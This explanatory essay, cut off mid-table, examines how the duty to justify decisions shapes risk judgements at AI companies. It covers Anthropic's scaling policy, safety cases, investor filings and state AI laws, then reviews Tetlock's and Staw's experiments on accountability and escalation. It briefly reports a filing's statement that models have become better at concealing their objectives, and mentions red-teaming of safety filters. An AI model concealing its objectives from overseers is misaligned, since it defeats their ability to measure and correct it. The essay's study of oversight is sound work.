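# How the need to justify decisions affects safety judgements at AI companies

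## To whom must AI companies justify safety decisions, and when?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models repeatedly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company or to release. They have to explain those decisions to directors, investors, regulators, outside reviewers, their own staff and the public. Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain oneself accountability, and they have studied its effect on judgement since the 1980s. In some experiments, people who expected to justify a view thought about it more carefully, while in others they mostly defended it. It is still unclear whether something similar happens to risk estimates at AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies and from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and little comes from AI companies.

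Accountability is people's expectation that they will have to explain and justify a judgement to someone who can reward or punish them. To describe a case, we need to know who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequences. An engineer who reports a test result answers to a manager for the quality of the test, and may earn a promotion or a rebuke. A chief executive who signs a stock-market filing answers to investors for its contents, and may end up in court. Accountability is pre-decisional when people learn, before they see the evidence or take a position, that they will have to justify their judgement, and post-decisional when they learn of this duty, or face it, after committing to a position. Experiments suggest that this timing changes how people reason.

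### From training to release

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which protections. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reported that sixteen companies had promised to publish one and four had done so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The current version (2026) gives enough detail to follow a new model from training to release. Other companies have their own procedures, so the steps below are only one example.

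Staff, sometimes with outside testers, first give the model tasks that stand in for dangerous abilities, such as solving problems in weapons-related biology or doing the work of an AI researcher. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra duties under a safety framework. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses another, for automated research, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

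No single test score answers either question. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Somebody has to weigh mixed evidence and commit to an answer, and accountability can affect this kind of judgement.

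The answer determines which protections apply. For the weapons threshold just described, Anthropic keeps filters that screen dangerous requests and answers, exempts only trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and guards the model's files against theft. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approves the relevant development or deployment decisions based on the risk assessments.

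Outsiders learn about all this from two kinds of document. A system card, published with a new model, describes the model's abilities, the safety tests and their results. A risk report states how much risk a company's models pose. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release but a risk report only every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Customers may therefore have used a model for months before the full report on it appears. The policy shortens this delay for the most capable and riskiest models. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed, it must publish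 an analysis of that model within 30 days.

### The safety case

Buhl and colleagues recommend something more demanding. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. A toy version for a chatbot has three steps:

- Claim: releasing this chatbot to the public will not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack.
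- Argument: a novice cannot make such a weapon without getting through one difficult laboratory stage, and the chatbot cannot get a novice through it.
- Evidence: in a trial, novices with the chatbot did no better at that stage than novices with an ordinary search engine.

The evidence here could be accurate and the claim still false, perhaps because the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, or because another route avoids the difficult stage. Readers can spot such gaps only if the developer has written out the argument linking the evidence to the claim, which is much of the reason for having safety cases. As Buhl and colleagues explain, readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Besides showing that it followed its safety framework, the developer has to show why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, which includes defending its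 choice of thresholds.

A company writes a safety case to argue that its system is safe enough, whereas in a risk report it can conclude that the risk is high. Anthropic promises in its policy to admit it when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. In practice the two forms overlap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) much as a safety case would, with a series of numbered claims followed by a list of limitations. One of the claims is that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

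In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-makers see it before they choose. Most of the audiences that AI companies face today get involved later.

### Boards and investors

A board of directors wants to know whether management has the risks under control, and it can normally replace a chief executive who does not. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board usually receives the report and the internal criticism only after that decision, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway,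 the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

The evidence on this audience's independence is mixed. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it first sells shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive who approves the risk reports, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. The founders together also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

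Investors want to know what could lose them money. Companies tell them before they buy shares, but usually long after deciding to release the models that earn the revenue. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 pages of Anthropic's 335-page filing. They range from losing key staff to AI that poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Investors can refuse to buy, or can sell later. Under US securities law, buyers can also sue for damages if such a filing contains a material false statement or omission.

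A company selling shares has reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, in case it is sued, but also to sound dependable. Ortutay notes that Anthropic also courts business customers with its reputation for safety. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's IPO filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, while Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it offers little to people who do not own shares. A filing can easily list many dangers and still sound mild, because risk factors describe what might happen but seldom how likely the company thinks it is.

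None of this shows that investors have ever changed a safety judgement. The public record on this point consists mainly of what one company told prospective buyers and how commentators interpreted it, with almost nothing on what large investors asked for in private. The warnings did not stop the offering on 19 November, which raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

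### Regulators

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report covering its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any part outside evaluators played. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a system card with the same information is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send a state agency its assessments of the risks from internal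 use. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The same law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the company's own framework. A company that makes such a statement, fails to publish a required document or fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

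New York's law is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment of a new frontier model, which the Act defines as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large developers must send a new state office a summary of internal-use risks every three months, unless they and the office agree on another schedule. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for false statements. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Lawmakers originally proposed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's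 *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois kept an audit requirement in its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. In a July 2026 note, Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require such audits.

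In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the market. The code itself carries no fines, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on such models or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

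The American laws let a company publish its account on the day of release, so a state regulator may first read the reasoning after the decision is final. Neither California nor New York requires a regulator to approve the risk assessment before release. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Each company also writes its own framework, and therefore part of the standard that the state can enforce against it.

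Both states ban false statements but excuse those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer whose estimate is wrong is protected if it can show sound reasons for it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk altogether. This prediction has no data behind it, and companies can't stay completely silent because they must publish assessments. It seems more plausible for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires.

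### Outside reviewers, staff and the public

Outside reviewers assess whether the reasoning in a risk report is sound. Anthropic commits to sending them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive has normally approved it, although the drafters usually consult some trusted outsiders beforehand. A full external review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers may publish their disagreements and comment on whether the redactions are justified, but they have no veto. Anthropic says it will try to schedule their work before the board's review and may later require this.

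Even a reviewer with the full report depends on what the company chose to include. Dario Amodei has called for independent auditors with "employee-like access" to AI companies, arguing that without them the public has little reason to trust what the companies say about safety (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

Staff are the only audience that reliably sees the argument while it can still change. Anthropic collects internal criticism of a draft risk report before approval and passes it up with the report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final version. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. They also have some legal protection if they go outside the company. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they may go to the attorney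 general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Their informal influence probably matters more, since researchers who lose confidence in the company may leave. But the company also pays them, and many will not want to be the colleague who delayed a launch.

The public asks the broadest question, whether the company should be doing this at all, and nearly always asks it after the decision is made. It can read system cards, redacted risk reports and the Public Benefit Report that Anthropic plans to publish every year. In the 2026 edition, Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work" (Anthropic, 2026). People can stop buying the product, press their representatives for laws, or protest. The day before Anthropic's share sale,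 critics published a statement on the dangers of the company's work. It has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement.

These dates combine features of pre-decisional and post-decisional accountability. Anthropic's assessors know before they run a test that they will have to write up the result, and they have not yet formally taken a position. But by then the company may have spent heavily on training the model and planned its launch, in which case it has very nearly decided to release it.

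### Distortion

All these audiences give assessors a reason to care about how an estimate will look as well as whether it is right. Distortion is a gap between the risk that a company's assessors believe exists and the risk that they report or act on. For example, an assessor might believe that the chance of a serious accident is 3% but write "below 1%", or report 3% but choose protections suited to a 0.3% risk. Someone who fears blame for a disaster may instead report more risk than they believe exists.

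An assessor who believes the risk is 1%, reports 1% and turns out to be wrong has made an honest mistake, not distorted the report. A harder case is an assessor whose belief drifts downwards while they prepare to defend the decision. Their estimate gets worse, but they still report what they believe, and even they may not notice the drift.

Outsiders can read what a company reports but can rarely learn what its assessors believed. A private estimate can be checked later only if somebody wrote it down before the official argument was developed, and companies seldom publish early drafts or individual assessors' numbers. New York's law will require developers to keep redacted information for five years, but this covers only passages cut from published documents, not doubts that were never included in a draft. Executives' public remarks are also a poor guide to how far a company's reports differ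 from its assessors' beliefs. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while Anthropic's August risk report claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The same person could sincerely believe both, because Amodei's estimate concerns AI as a whole and the report's claim concerns particular models at a particular date.

Actions are not much easier to interpret. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a slowdown for safety reasons. Deutscher describes it as a delay of at least six weeks in the first phase of training the next frontier model, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Even if readers knew which it was, they could not tell whether Anthropic's own assessors thought the risk called for six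 weeks.

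## When does having to justify a choice improve thinking, and when does it harden it?

In a typical laboratory study of judgement before the 1980s, participants worked alone and nobody asked them to explain their answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock thought this left out something important, since people at work nearly always answer to somebody. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 essay, he proposed studying the decision-maker as a politician who wants to keep the approval of the people they answer to.

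Tetlock also assumed that people avoid hard thinking when something easier will do. How they prepare to justify themselves then depends on whether they know what their audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position. Suppose an analyst knows that the boss considers a project safe, and has not yet said anything about it. The easy course is conformity, agreeing with the boss and skipping the analysis. If the analyst doesn't know the boss's view, they have to anticipate objections to their own view from any direction, which Tetlock called pre-emptive self-criticism. But if the analyst told the boss last week that the project was safe, a change of mind might look weak or incompetent. Most of the effort then goes into defensive bolstering, gathering reasons for the position already taken and dismissing reasons against it.

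People can also mix these strategies. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) points out that someone facing an unknown audience might guess where it stands, move part of the way there and still think hard about objections. Or they might pick a middle position without much thought to avoid an argument.

### Known audiences, unknown audiences and first impressions

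Tetlock tested the first half of this model in a 1983 study, *Accountability and complexity of thought*. Participants gave their views on controversial political issues. Some expected to justify those views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to someone whose politics they did not know. Psych Safety reports that people who knew their audience's politics moved their stated positions closer to the audience's views, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who did not know their audience's politics kept their positions, but they thought in more complex ways and seemed to anticipate counterarguments.

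Complexity here means integrative complexity, which trained readers score from 1 to 7. Someone who writes that executing criminals is barbaric, whatever the crime, scores 1. Someone who thinks that some crimes deserve death but also worries about executing the innocent scores 3, because they see two sides without connecting them. Someone who works out how the two sides fit together scores 5. They might, for example, support execution only for the most vicious crimes and only when guilt is beyond doubt. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can get the same score, because it depends only on how they arrange their reasons.

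In Tetlock's other 1983 study, *Accountability and the perseverance of first impressions*, participants read the same evidence from a murder case in different orders and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they read first, so the same facts can lead to different verdicts. This bias shrank when participants knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but not when they found out only afterwards. By then they had not announced a verdict, but they had probably formed an early impression that affected how they interpreted the later evidence. Learning at that point that they had to justify their verdict could make them think harder about their conclusion, but it could not change how they had read the evidence.

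### Thinking before and after taking a position

The 1989 experiment examined all three strategies. Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 participants about four issues: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They told a quarter of the participants that their answers would stay anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some learned that this partner was liberal, some learned that the partner was conservative, and some learned nothing about the partner's views.

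The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on the issues and then rated each policy on scales such as "foolish" to "wise". The other half rated the policies first. The partner would see the ratings, but the researchers promised to keep the written thoughts confidential. This makes it less likely that participants were just showing off in what they wrote.

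These are the average complexity scores of the written thoughts:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they had not yet taken a position and did not know their audience's views. Once they had taken a position, expecting any of the three audiences lowered their complexity score, and those expecting an audience whose views they did not know had one of the lowest scores in the table. Participants who gave their ratings first also wrote down more thoughts on the side that most of them favoured, and their thoughts matched their ratings more closely.

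People also conformed to their expected partner's views, but only if they wrote down their thoughts first, not if they rated the policies straight away. Tetlock and colleagues had instead predicted that people would shift more or less automatically, whether or not they had time to think. In the first group, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, those who expected no conversation averaged 4.8, those expecting a liberal partner 5.5, and those expecting a conservative 4.4. These shifts shrank when the researchers adjusted statistically for the thoughts people had listed. Some participants had probably imagined the issue from their partner's point of view and been partly persuaded.

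In a 2017 interview with Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own when it leaves. If an assessor does this without really being persuaded, their report is distorted, meaning that it differs from what they believe.

Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to defend it. Anonymous participants scored about the same whether or not they had taken a position first. This also surprised the researchers, who had expected that doing so would narrow people's thinking even if nobody was going to question them.

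All the participants who were due to have a conversation knew about it before they gave any opinion, whereas some readers in the murder-trial study were surprised by having to justify their views. But the participants who rated first did their thinking after recording a position. For an AI company, telling assessors at the outset that they will have to write a public report may therefore not be enough. They also need time to think before anyone asks them for an answer.

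There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. A score of 2.05 is still low on a seven-point scale, between seeing one side of an issue and seeing two. Thinking about capital punishment for five minutes is very different from testing a model for weeks. The partner was an equal who could at most make the conversation awkward, whereas a chief executive can end someone's career. Most participants were also liberals, and those who held to liberal positions when facing a conservative were no more self-critical than those who gave way. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this to the liberal surroundings. If so, people may feel little need to examine a view that everyone around them shares, even when they know the person about to question them disagrees.

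### Which audiences encourage open-minded thought?

By the late 1990s, there were enough such experiments for Lerner and Tetlock to review the whole field. Their 1999 review concluded that accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking under the following conditions:

- People learn of the duty to justify before they form an opinion. They can then still follow the evidence wherever it leads, without having to take anything back.
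- They do not know the audience's views, so they can't just agree with it.
- The audience wants an accurate answer. If it wants reassurance, the best preparation is to think of something reassuring to say.
- The audience is reasonably well informed. People have little reason to repair a weak argument if nobody listening could spot the weakness.
- The audience asks how they reached the judgement more than how it turned out. Someone whose fate depends on the result alone may worry more about bad luck than about reasoning well.
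- The audience has a legitimate reason to ask. In a passage that Beck quotes, the review warns that people who think an audience has no business influencing them may assert their views more forcefully or stop trying.

These conditions are hard to meet all at once. Lerner and Tetlock drew them from separate experiments, so we can't tell from them how much is lost when one isn't met. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

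An outside expert who reviews an AI company's risk report could meet most of these conditions, since the reviewer knows the subject, wants to know whether the reasoning is sound and may not have revealed an opinion. But at Anthropic, as described earlier, outside reviewers normally receive the report after the chief executive has approved it. The drafters may still write more carefully because they know a reviewer will read the report, but the company already has a position to defend when the reviewer's questions arrive. Investors who have put billions into a company may also be well informed, but the company knows they want the next model to be ready on time. Public critics may not seem legitimate to the company, and if it regards them as hostile, it can easily treat their questions as attacks.

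It is hard to keep an audience's views unknown inside an organisation, because staff are good at working out what the boss wants. Tetlock's 1985 essay singled out the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy" as a possible remedy worth studying. Multiple advocacy is a structured debate between advocates from different parts of an organisation. According to Psych Safety, George considered it crucial that the top leaders do not reveal their own views.

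### More effort does not always mean more accuracy

Most of the results so far concern how hard or how openly people think. A complex essay on capital punishment is no more accurate than a simple one, because the question has no agreed right answer. But a risk estimate can be right or wrong, so we also need experiments that checked people's judgements against the facts.

Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Tetlock and Kim in which participants predicted aspects of other people's personalities. People are usually too confident in such predictions. Expecting to justify them reduced this overconfidence, while making the task seem more important increased it. So reminding assessors how much depends on their answer may be a poor substitute for asking them to explain it.

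In other experiments, accountability made judgement worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list several, including one in which accountable people were more easily distracted by uninformative details. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Suppose we predict that a student will get poor grades because the student studies for only three hours a week. Learning that the student also plays tennis and has a brother shouldn't change our prediction, but people tend to move theirs back towards the average, as if the extra facts had weakened the useful one. In a 1989 study, Tetlock and Boettger found that people who expected to justify their predictions did this more. They were trying to take everything into account, including things they should have ignored.

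Safety assessors have many chances to make the same mistake. Suppose testers find that a model can carry out every step of a dangerous task. They also report that it writes poor poetry, answers politely and often gets dates wrong. A conscientious assessor who tries to weigh all of this might end up less worried than one who looked only at the dangerous task.

Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, argue that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it alone or make it worse. The effect depends partly on what causes the error. If people go wrong because they stopped looking too early, as in the murder-trial study, more effort should help. If they go wrong because they use information they should ignore, more effort can hurt. If they lack a skill, such as knowing how to combine two probabilities, more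 effort may make no difference.

### Commitment and escalation

In the 1989 experiment, people did their bolstering on paper, a few minutes after ticking some boxes. Barry Staw, who studies organisations, had already looked at commitments of imaginary money in a 1976 study, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. In it, 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that a previous executive had made this choice. Everyone then read that the chosen division had performed either well or badly over the next few years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

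Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave their chosen division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave about $8 million to $10 million. Even if investing more was sensible, the division's prospects can't explain the difference, because students who had inherited the bad investment saw the same results and spent less on it. Staw's explanation was that people responsible for the failure spent more to show that they had been right all along. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

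Later findings were less clear-cut. In Staw (1978), participants played a decision-maker at the World Bank whose chosen project suffers a financial setback. They seemed to interpret information differently depending on whether they had previously succeeded or failed, which might explain why some stayed more committed than others. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both add to escalation, but that escalation can happen without them. Attempts to repeat the 1976 result have had mixed success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of replications, lists one failure and one mixed result, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support.

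Staw's students mainly had to justify their decisions to themselves. Fox and Staw's 1979 study, *The trapped administrator*, added pressure from other people. Participants played administrators whose policy was failing. Some had insecure jobs, and some answered to a board that was sceptical of the policy. According to Tetlock and colleagues' summary, administrators facing both conditions were the most likely to put more resources into the policy.

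This finding complicates the design of oversight, because a sceptical board may improve a decision before it is made but have the opposite effect afterwards. Once a policy is in place, an insecure manager may see the board's doubts as a threat and feel safest insisting that the policy is working. The board then hears a more confident defence, even though the policy is worse. Tetlock gave Beck the example of Lyndon Johnson, who became more committed to the Vietnam War, but added that governments sometimes abandon failing policies instead.

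One way to reduce escalation is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this idea in a working organisation because most of the earlier evidence came from students. They found that it reduced escalation in some circumstances. An AI company could do something similar by having some people decide to build a model and others judge whether it is safe to release, although they might all still work for the same chief executive.

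These studies measured how much people spent, not how they estimated risk. We can infer that someone who keeps funding a failing project probably also believes, or at least says, that its prospects are better than they are. But the participants could have spent the money for other reasons, such as a wish to look consistent.

### When the audiences disagree

The experiments above mostly gave people one audience. AI companies have several, which often want different things. An investor may want the model released by spring, while an outside reviewer wants another month of tests. Conforming to the audience's view doesn't work well in this situation, because agreeing with one audience annoys the other.

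In *Coping With Accountability Cross-Pressures* (2000), Green, Visser and Tetlock studied how people respond when they must answer to audiences that disagree. People in this position may put off the decision, pass it to someone else or look for a complex compromise that both sides could accept. A good compromise takes much more effort than delay or buck-passing. Tetlock also told Beck that answering to too many audiences can cause "analysis paralysis".

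Assessors at an AI company could ask for one more evaluation, send the question up to the board, or recommend releasing the model only to trusted customers. Any of these might be right. Another evaluation is worth waiting for if its result could change the decision, and a limited release may cut the risk a great deal. But assessors could also choose these options just to avoid an argument, and the written recommendation might look the same either way.

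Compromise is especially risky on questions of fact. A company can reasonably split the difference between a launch in March and a launch in May. But if one group thinks the chance of a serious accident is 1% and another thinks it is 9%, writing 5% may satisfy everyone, but their acceptance is not evidence that it is right.

### The same assessment, before and after an announcement

The following invented example applies these findings to a safety decision. We inferred the difference between its two versions from experiments on other kinds of judgement.

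A team of five has to judge whether a chatbot would help novices to make a biological weapon. In a trial, 40 novices attempt a harmless version of the most difficult laboratory stage. Nine of the 20 who can use the chatbot succeed, compared with five of the 20 who have only a search engine. The gap could easily be luck, but it could also reflect a real and worrying improvement. One team member notices that the chatbot gives much better instructions when users break a request into small questions, which few of the novices did.

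In the first version, the company has not set a launch date and nobody on the team has said what they expect to find. The team knows that an outside expert will question their reasoning, but not what the expert thinks. So they try to guess what the expert will ask, such as why each group had only 20 people and what would have happened if the novices had known about the small questions. They can't answer, so they run a larger trial in which they teach the novices the trick. Until the results come in, they write that they do not know whether the chatbot gives dangerous help.

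In the second version, the company has announced that the chatbot will launch on 1 March, and in January the team leader assured the chief executive that it would pass. The same results arrive in February. The leader now writes, truthfully, that the trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups and that few novices thought of breaking up their requests. Nobody was looking for reasons to doubt the result, so the report doesn't mention that a trial this small would usually miss an improvement as large as the one observed. The team concludes that the chatbot does not give dangerous help.

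The 1989 experiment is the best reason to expect this difference. In both versions, the team knows from the start that it will have to justify its answer, but in the second its leader has already given one. Staw's experiments also support this expectation, since the leader is personally responsible for an assurance that now looks doubtful. If the leader's job is at risk and the outside expert is known to be sceptical, Fox and Staw's result suggests that the leader will defend the assurance even more strongly. The murder-trial study is less relevant here, because its participants differed in when they learned they would have to justify their judgements, and this team always knew.

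The other four members of the team have not promised anything, so defensive bolstering does not obviously apply to them. But they know from the announcement what the chief executive hopes to hear, and they may conform. In February, nobody could tell bolstering from conformity, because both lead to the same reassuring report. The difference would become visible if the chief executive said that a delay would be fine, because the four might start to mention their doubts while the leader would still have January's assurance to defend.

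In practice, the difference could be smaller than the experiments suggest, because professional assessors have weeks to think, colleagues who criticise their drafts and reputations that depend on catching problems. It could also be larger, because they may have friendships, careers and valuable shares at stake. Tetlock warned Beck that laboratory results are hard to extrapolate to the outside world, where people answer to several audiences at once and try to influence them.

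If a company's risk estimate clearly drops after it announces a launch, its assessors may have become defensive, or the company may have added a filter or finished a better trial in the meantime. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to show the same evidence to assessors who had made no promises and did not know the launch date, and see whether they reached the same estimate.

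## Why would a defensible number win over an accurate one?

A defensible number is one that someone chooses because its source or method is easy to justify, whether or not it is their best estimate. Suppose an assessor thinks a risk is about 20%, mostly from experience with similar systems, but a published study puts it at 5%. If a regulator asks about the 5%, the assessor can hand over the study. Explaining the 20% would take an hour, and the regulator might still not believe it. Reporting 5% becomes more attractive the more the assessor dreads that conversation.

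The experiments closest to this situation concern shopping, student grades, new drugs and advertisements.

### Choosing what is easiest to explain

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) proposed that people facing a difficult choice look for or construct reasons that help them decide and justify the choice to themselves and others. This can lead them to choose badly, because an option can be easy to argue for without being any better.

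Simonson (1989) had already shown this in *Choice Based on Reasons*, where 372 students chose between products that were each described by two numbers. In one choice, a six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, while another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Some students also saw a third beer, which cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75. Nobody should want it, because the $2.80 beer is just as good and costs less. It also doesn't affect whether ten points of quality are worth another 90 cents. But it gives anyone who picks the $2.80 beer a way to justify the choice, since that beer is clearly better than another one on the list. Other students instead saw a third beer that was clearly worse than the $1.90 one.

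An option tends to become more popular when it sits next to a clearly worse version of itself. Researchers call this the attraction effect. To see whether accountability strengthens it, Simonson promised some students complete confidentiality. The others learned that a booklet would list their choices by name, that the class would evaluate them and that they might have to justify them. These are the shares who chose the $2.80 beer:

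| Beers on offer | Confidential choice | Choice the class would evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $1.90 and $2.80 beers | 64% | 73% |
| Both, plus one clearly worse than the $2.80 beer | 67% | 87% |
| Both, plus one clearly worse than the $1.90 beer | 57% | 53% |

Changing the irrelevant third beer moved the $2.80 beer's share by 10 percentage points among students whose choices were confidential and by 34 points among students who expected the class to evaluate them. Averaged across the two beers and a similar pair of cars, the shift was about 17 points larger among students who expected to be evaluated.

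Simonson attributes this to students not knowing their classmates' tastes. Classmates might disagree that quality matters more than price, but nobody can deny that paying less for the same quality is better. Simonson asked another 100 students to predict the class's reaction, and they thought an option that clearly beat another would be easier to justify and less likely to be criticized.

One of the participants who thought aloud while choosing a supermarket shows how this can happen. They had rated distance 10 out of 10 for importance and variety only 4, and they first picked the nearest shop. They then noticed that a second shop, farther away, had more items than a third and was half a mile closer than it, and switched to the second. They were right that it was better than the third shop on both counts, but it was still farther away than their first choice.

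Options also gained about 17.5 points on average from being in the middle. In a pilot study with 147 students, accountability made middle options even more attractive, but in the main study it made almost no difference. Students thought that choosing a middle option would attract less criticism, but not that it would be easier to justify. Someone can therefore play safe either by choosing an option that few people will question or by choosing one they can defend well if questioned.

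We should be careful about applying this to larger decisions. *The Limits of Attraction* points out that people buying a television look at the pictures on the screens and seldom compare two unnamed brands by a quality score and a price. It counts only five studies that found an attraction effect with less artificial options. This is a serious problem for claims about shoppers. It may be a smaller one for claims about committees, because managers choosing between three plans for releasing an AI model may well see a short table of scores and costs, much like the one Simonson gave students.

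### Retreating to the default

Tetlock and Boettger's 1989 experiment shows how much irrelevant facts weakened accountable people's predictions, and what number those predictions moved to.

The researchers asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. They told participants to answer 3.0, about the average at Berkeley, if they felt they had no useful information. Some participants learned only how long Robert studied. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. Two more groups received relevant details that either supported the evidence about study hours or pointed the other way. Half the participants in each group expected a taped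 interview about how they had used the information.

The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0:

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and supporting details | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and contradictory details | 0.18 | 0.08 |

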